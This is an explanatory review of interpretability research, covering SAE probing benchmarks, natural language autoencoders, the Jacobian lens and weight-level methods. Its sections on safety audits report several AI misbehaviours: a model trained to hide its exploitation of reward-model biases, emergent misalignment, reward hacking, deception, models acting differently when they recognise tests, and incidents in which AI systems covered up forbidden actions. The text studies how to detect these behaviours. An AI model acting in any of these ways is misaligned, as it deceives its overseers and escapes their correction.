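Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on SAE latents did slightly better than probes trained on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was too weak. The earlier study took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text, and its baseline did the same with each dimension of the original activations. Taking the maximum works badly for the baseline because individual dimensions of the residual stream have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the SAE probes access to all tokens, the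 SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also combine tokens, using a learned weighted average.

SAEs seemed more useful for finding errors in data, although logistic regression could expose the same errors. One SAE latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. By majority vote, three language models judged about a quarter of a sample of the dataset's labels to be wrong. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did.

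SAEs with better reconstruction were not clearly better for probing. Across eight designs published in 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar experiment on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those that contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals. The hardest test used prompts and jailbreaks from sources absent from the training data, as well as harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

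A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on this test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected probes with few latents to generalise better.

The researchers had trained the original SAEs without any conversations written by the model. Further training on such conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation. The reconstruction had therefore lost relevant information, so choosing better latents could not have solved the whole problem.

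SAEs did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently. For instance, a probe could partly separate them by whether they ended in brackets. Correcting this may have improved the linear probes too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They said their own results alone would not have justified this, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They still considered SAEs useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour, but suspected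 that the field had invested too much in them.

Marks, an author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that these experiments test whether relying on few concepts helps a classifier, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE lacks the right concepts. Marks's objection explains why SAE probes might not outperform ordinary ones, but not why the reconstruction had lost information.

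### A benchmark and its audit

*SAEBench* extends the comparison to many tasks and SAE designs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and evaluated them with eight metrics. Besides reconstruction, automated interpretability and absorption, these include:

- Sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few latents can classify text.
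- RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French.
- Unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge of a subject while leaving other knowledge intact.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which builds on the experiment with professors and nurses in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and measures how much a biased classifier improves after the removal of latents for the unwanted cue.
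- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class suffers.

The best design depended on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than other SAEs at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better practical performance. They also noted that simple baselines beat SAEs on several tasks.

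These rankings depend on the reliability of the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, examined six metrics, including a later version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. He first evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the TPP score with 50 latents removed was 23% of its mean, compared with 0.2% for the 113-dataset probing test.

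SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. In one experiment, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of ten latents.

Chanin then used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, so he could measure how many true features each SAE had found. He compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the 4,096 most common true features. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the recovery of true features. For sparse probing, the correlations were about 0.5 to 0.9 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room for.

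Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but leaves their advantages in sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Chanin did not check the absorption metric.

Even the better metrics can't guide small design decisions. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores from different metrics and settings. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version won with each seed. Researchers who compare similar SAEs using one training run each may therefore be choosing based on the random seed rather than the design.

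### Transformers with random weights

A useful measure of interpretability should also give a lower score when a model has learned nothing to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third version was the model before training. They trained the same kind of SAE on each version.

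A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the label to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAEs on random transformers scored about as well as those on trained ones. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred.

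A possible explanation, suggested by the control, is that even a random transformer gives the same token a similar representation each time, so an SAE can learn latents for particular tokens. These latents are easy to label, as Bricken and colleagues found with shuffled weights in 2023.

Heap and colleagues could tell the models apart by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the measure is the entropy

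$$-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. The experiment therefore shows only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation, not that the latents of trained models are meaningless. High entropy is not sufficient evidence either, because the control with random embeddings had the highest entropy.

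### Partly random sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with known features.

Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. The researchers gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

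When every feature was equally common, the difference was even greater. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered only three. BatchTopK still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues' SAEs found nearly all the features in artificial data, but that data had only two features per dimension, compared with 32 in the new task. The new task is close to the theoretical limit, since by the compressed-sensing formula, identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 20 × ln(160), or 100, dimensions, up to a constant factor. Features in real models may be less crowded, and they are correlated, unlike those in this test. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one.

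For real activations, the group used three designs in which part of the SAE could not learn freely:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary vectors throughout training. Only the encoder learns when to use each vector.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder rows, which largely determine the inputs that activate each latent. The thresholds and dictionary vectors can still learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its dictionary vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

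These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents, 160 of them active on average, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But each score for the partly random SAEs comes from the best frozen design for that test, and no single design matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder produced the probing score, while the soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score and was weaker at probing.

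The small gaps are not all due to chance. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gap of 0.03 in probing was not significant. According to Chanin's audit, two single runs of this probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which helps explain that result.

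The frozen designs are also less random than their names suggest. The frozen decoder in the table drew its vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they already tended to point in the directions in which activations vary most. If a true feature is perpendicular to a soft-frozen vector's starting direction, the vector can turn towards the feature until their cosine similarity is 0.6, while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about a feature, even though it can't align with it exactly.

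Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, compared with 0.55 when the decoder was frozen. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for editing, though small adjustments are enough.

For probing, chance may explain more of the result. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the test uses only the best one. A good score shows that the dictionary contains a useful latent, but not that training discovered the concept. The group describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and proposes that any new design should clearly beat the frozen versions.

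### Known and unknown concepts

Most of the practical tests start with a concept that someone has already named, so researchers can collect examples and train a probe specifically for it. An SAE learns without labels and may divide the data differently. But probes can't be trained to detect concepts that nobody has thought to label. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or acting on known ones.

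The negative studies are compatible with this argument. In both the probing study and DeepMind's experiment, researchers found unexpected problems in their data by reading the latents. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, Nanda agreed that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, but he was unsure whether this justified making SAEs the field's main focus.

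The use of SAEs for discovery also needs to be tested against baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their SAEs' discoveries with logistic regression, though they did so after the SAEs had shown them what to look for. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering, which can suggest useful groupings without revealing the model's true concepts. It remained unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that examine only a model's inputs and outputs and need no compute-intensive training.

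Marks sees most of the value in cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. The experiment with professors and nurses was such a case, since a probe for gender would have needed examples that separated gender from profession. However, later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well. Marks accepted that this showed the task was easier than it had seemed and reduced confidence that the method would work on harder tasks, but maintained that the general argument held.

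Whether this matters in practice depends on how often such data is truly unavailable. One person replying to Marks questioned whether the problem would arise if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described its new approach as "pragmatic interpretability". The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would use whatever method worked best, including simple ones such as probes and prompting.

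The team had already explained much of its reasoning in March. Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs could recover a model's true concepts, and were not sure such concepts exist. But they thought an imperfect explanation could still help people debug a model or discover that it was only pretending to be aligned. Without a list of true features, they could not tell whether a better SAE brought them closer to these goals. They therefore reasoned that a method that would eventually help with ambitious tasks should already make something new possible. The team turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

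## Reading models for safety audits (2025–2026)

Despite Google DeepMind's negative results, SAEs still seemed suited to discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Safety audits often require this, because investigators examining a model for harmful tendencies, often before its release, may start with only a strange transcript. Both OpenAI and Anthropic used SAEs for this work. By mid-2026, Anthropic had also developed two methods that describe activations directly in words.

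### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same result with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For example, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

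To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations from pre-training text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these latents, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and found ten that stood out for how often they made its answers malicious.

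The strongest of the ten latents, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many kinds of characters during pre-training. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making insecure code more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Reasoning models provided some independent support, since their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

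The latent's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the misalignment score had risen above zero. The score rose only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

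Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short fine-tuning run. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But testing which of the 100 mattered still required knowing what behaviour to measure. They also said that SAEs had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, but did not measure this.

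Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes persona directions extracted before misaligned fine-tuning, and compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions. This design makes it less likely that the directions merely describe a model that is already misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The group also searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents, and the matches included recurring stories about villains and domination.

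### Evaluation awareness in system cards

Anthropic publishes each major model with a system card, a report on its capabilities and safety tests. In recent cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

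Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and measured how its behaviour changed. Some of the experiments used honeypots, which are scenarios designed to tempt a model to misbehave.

Anthropic trained an SAE for Claude Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the SAE's latents included ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The investigators used gradients to estimate which latents affected a given action. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

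Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports evidence that the model internally represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive, and reports that the model does not always mention its awareness of tests or grading. Anthropic found that internal representations in Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

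Active "guilt" or "deception" latents don't show that a model feels guilt or is deceptive. The inhibition experiments are more informative because they test whether a representation affects behaviour.

### Thousands of latents per transcript

An SAE on the residual stream describes one token at a time. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations to interpret. Many of the latents concern syntax or particular words and have nothing to do with safety.

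In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson try a simple remedy, the turn-averaged SAE. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one user message or one answer, and train an SAE on the averages. The 500-token answer then has only 100 active latents.

They compared this with an ordinary SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged latent was for incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

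Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of latent on a larger set of messages and answers. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description 77% of the time. But when it had to use the latents to pick out one message or answer from ten, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. Ordinary latents often contain specific words from the text, which makes the right choice easier.

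Averaging also weakens brief signals. If a deception latent activates at 5 on one token out of 500 and is inactive on the rest, its direction contributes only 0.01 to the average. A turn-averaged SAE is therefore better suited to finding the general character of an answer than to finding a single suspicious step. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### Putting activations into words

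Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, such as which language a text is in. They are trained on activations paired with questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits the training to properties that someone can label. The question can also suggest an answer.

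Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is an activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

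$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, which gradients can't pass through. For the open models in the study, the verbalizer generated several descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those that gave the most accurate reconstructions. A penalty also kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary language.

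This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions accounted for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and this share rose to 60–80% after reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the share, so the two parts were probably not relying on a hidden code.

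### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The auditors suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This strongly supports the reading, because the search could easily have found nothing.

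In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were already active at the original problem.

The team also studied a prompt that asked for a random odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of the activation and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two results made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt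 and did not replicate in the public version.

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them indicated a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, this method flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being in a test. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

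These changes show that the measure tracks evaluation awareness, but not how accurately. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The group also notes that linear probes, or simply asking the model afterwards, might detect awareness too. As with SAEs, NLAs would have to be compared with these simpler methods to show that they are worth the expense.

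### The danger of invented detail

Descriptions from NLAs often contain false statements about the text. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes are more often correct than names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

The reconstructor provides a weak check on whether a description's claims are true. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one does, but the difference is too noisy to judge a single claim. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

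More seriously, these checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can read. Auditors want to know about a model's intentions and beliefs, and they have nothing to check those claims against. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that is absent from the activation. Activation oracles have the same problem. When the group trained its own, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10%, and one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason for an answer about electronic locks.

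### A model with a hidden objective

One way around the lack of a known answer is to audit a model whose hidden behavior the testers already know. In 2025, a group of researchers including Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits* and had replied to DeepMind's results, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for this purpose. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. To succeed, an auditor has to find out that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

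When Bricken and others tested AI agents as auditors, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an NLA and an SAE, both trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA and chat access to the model could find its objective without seeing its training data. A typical agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions linking this to known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably improve the agents' results.

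The comparison has some limits. The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge from the synthetic documents. An NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the objective, and the researchers had chosen the successful layer because earlier work had located a relevant feature there. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. When agents could search only the pre-training data, they often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them.

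### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), is designed to show which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Unlike the logit lens, it first corrects for what later layers typically do to an activation. It doesn't need a second model to write descriptions.

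A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each entry of one vector changes each entry of another. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

averaged over positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 passages of text. They then read an activation $h_\ell$ with

$$\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

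where norm is the model's final normalisation step. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the output step reads the score for "soccer" from the second, and a middle layer stores the concept as (1, 0). The later layers add the first coordinate to the second. Without normalisation, the logit lens gives "soccer" a score of 0. The Jacobian of the later layers has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives "soccer" a score of 1.

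Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the stream, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of sparse combinations of these directions, usually up to 25 at a time, the J-space. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variance, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" one changed its answer to "Rugby".

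To test whether directions outside the J-space would work as well, the researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and adjusted both to the same size. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

The method selects directions by their effect on the output, so the J-space is bound to have some relationship to what the model says. More surprisingly, the model also uses the J-space for reasoning that it doesn't write out. When it had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text.

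Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible in the brain when many specialised processes can read it from a shared store. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the brain's full architecture, and take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

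In audits, the lens revealed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's answers. In some tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, it revealed "reward" and "bias". But the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

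### Checking the different tools

The tools differ in what they need for training, what they can discover and how an auditor can test their readings:

| | Labelled data needed? | Can it reveal something unexpected? | What would count against a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No, only the concept it was trained on | Errors on new labelled examples |
| SAE latent | No, but someone must interpret it | Yes, if the dictionary has a latent for it | Activation on unrelated text, or no effect when steering |
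| Activation oracle | Yes, questions with known answers | Only if someone asks about it | A different answer to a reworded question |
| NLA | No, but training starts from written summaries | Yes | Conflict with the text, the training data or another method |
| Jacobian lens | No | Yes, if a single token can name it | No change in behaviour when exchanging or removing the word's direction |

The readings can fail in different ways. An SAE or a Jacobian lens applies a fixed calculation, so it can't produce a made-up explanation, but people can misread its short list of latents or words. An NLA produces a full explanation, which is easier to understand but harder to trust because it can be made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and checking those hypotheses with other methods. The Russian example worked because the description pointed to something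 outside the model that the auditors could look for. When the claim is that a model privately suspects a test, auditors have nothing outside the model to check, so they depend on interventions and on agreement between methods.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has focused more on work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The main applications are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on model cognition and on how training generalises. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

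One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of real incidents in which AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

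The amount of compute each tool needs will affect which ones can do this work. For an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to use NLAs on every token during a large model's training, but think that SAEs or linear probes might need little enough compute to do so.

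## Neurons and weights reconsidered (2025–2026)

Most auditing tools require training something besides the model, such as an SAE, a probe or a verbalizer. This takes compute, and the trained tool can misrepresent the model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for ways to interpret a network without a learned dictionary of activations. Some focused on the weights, while others returned to individual neurons, which much of the field had abandoned as too polysemantic.

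### Sparse and decomposed weights

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so even a small circuit involves many weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They trained the models on Python code, then searched for the smallest set of components that could still do each of several simple tasks.

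The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

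Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A weight-sparse model is separate from the models people use, so its circuits don't explain how those models work. The group had only preliminary results on linking the two kinds of model.

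Parameter decomposition starts from a finished model and splits its weights into parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

For each input $x$, a small extra network estimates the importance of each part as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and training requires the model's output to stay almost the same. A part with importance 0 must therefore have little effect on the output, whether it is on, off or somewhere in between. A penalty keeps the importance values low, so that the model needs as few parts as possible for each input.

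The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. Large models are harder because the decomposition has at least as many parameters as the weights it describes, and training it means running the model repeatedly with altered weights. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has since applied a related method called VPD to a language model.

### Cars and dogs in InceptionV1

The case against reading single neurons began with image networks. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which one neuron detects cars from the pattern of windows above wheels, and its output then spreads to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, the network could store information about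 cars across the dog neurons, and later layers could recover it from the combination.

Nick Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at Goodfire, no longer believes this. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that no later neuron reads the combination. If the network had stored the car there for later use, some neuron should have weights that pick out the car and cancel the dogs. Cammarata concludes that the dog neurons had simply generalised to cars. The team never saw another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

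Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Elhage and colleagues considered a hidden similarity of this kind in 2022 but thought it less likely than superposition. The argument about the car circuit is stronger because anyone can check it against the weights, whereas the V shape is another judgement about what some pictures have in common.

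### Retrained image networks

New experiments support the essay better than the reinterpretation of old examples does. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

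Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, which would have made the smaller networks harder to interpret.

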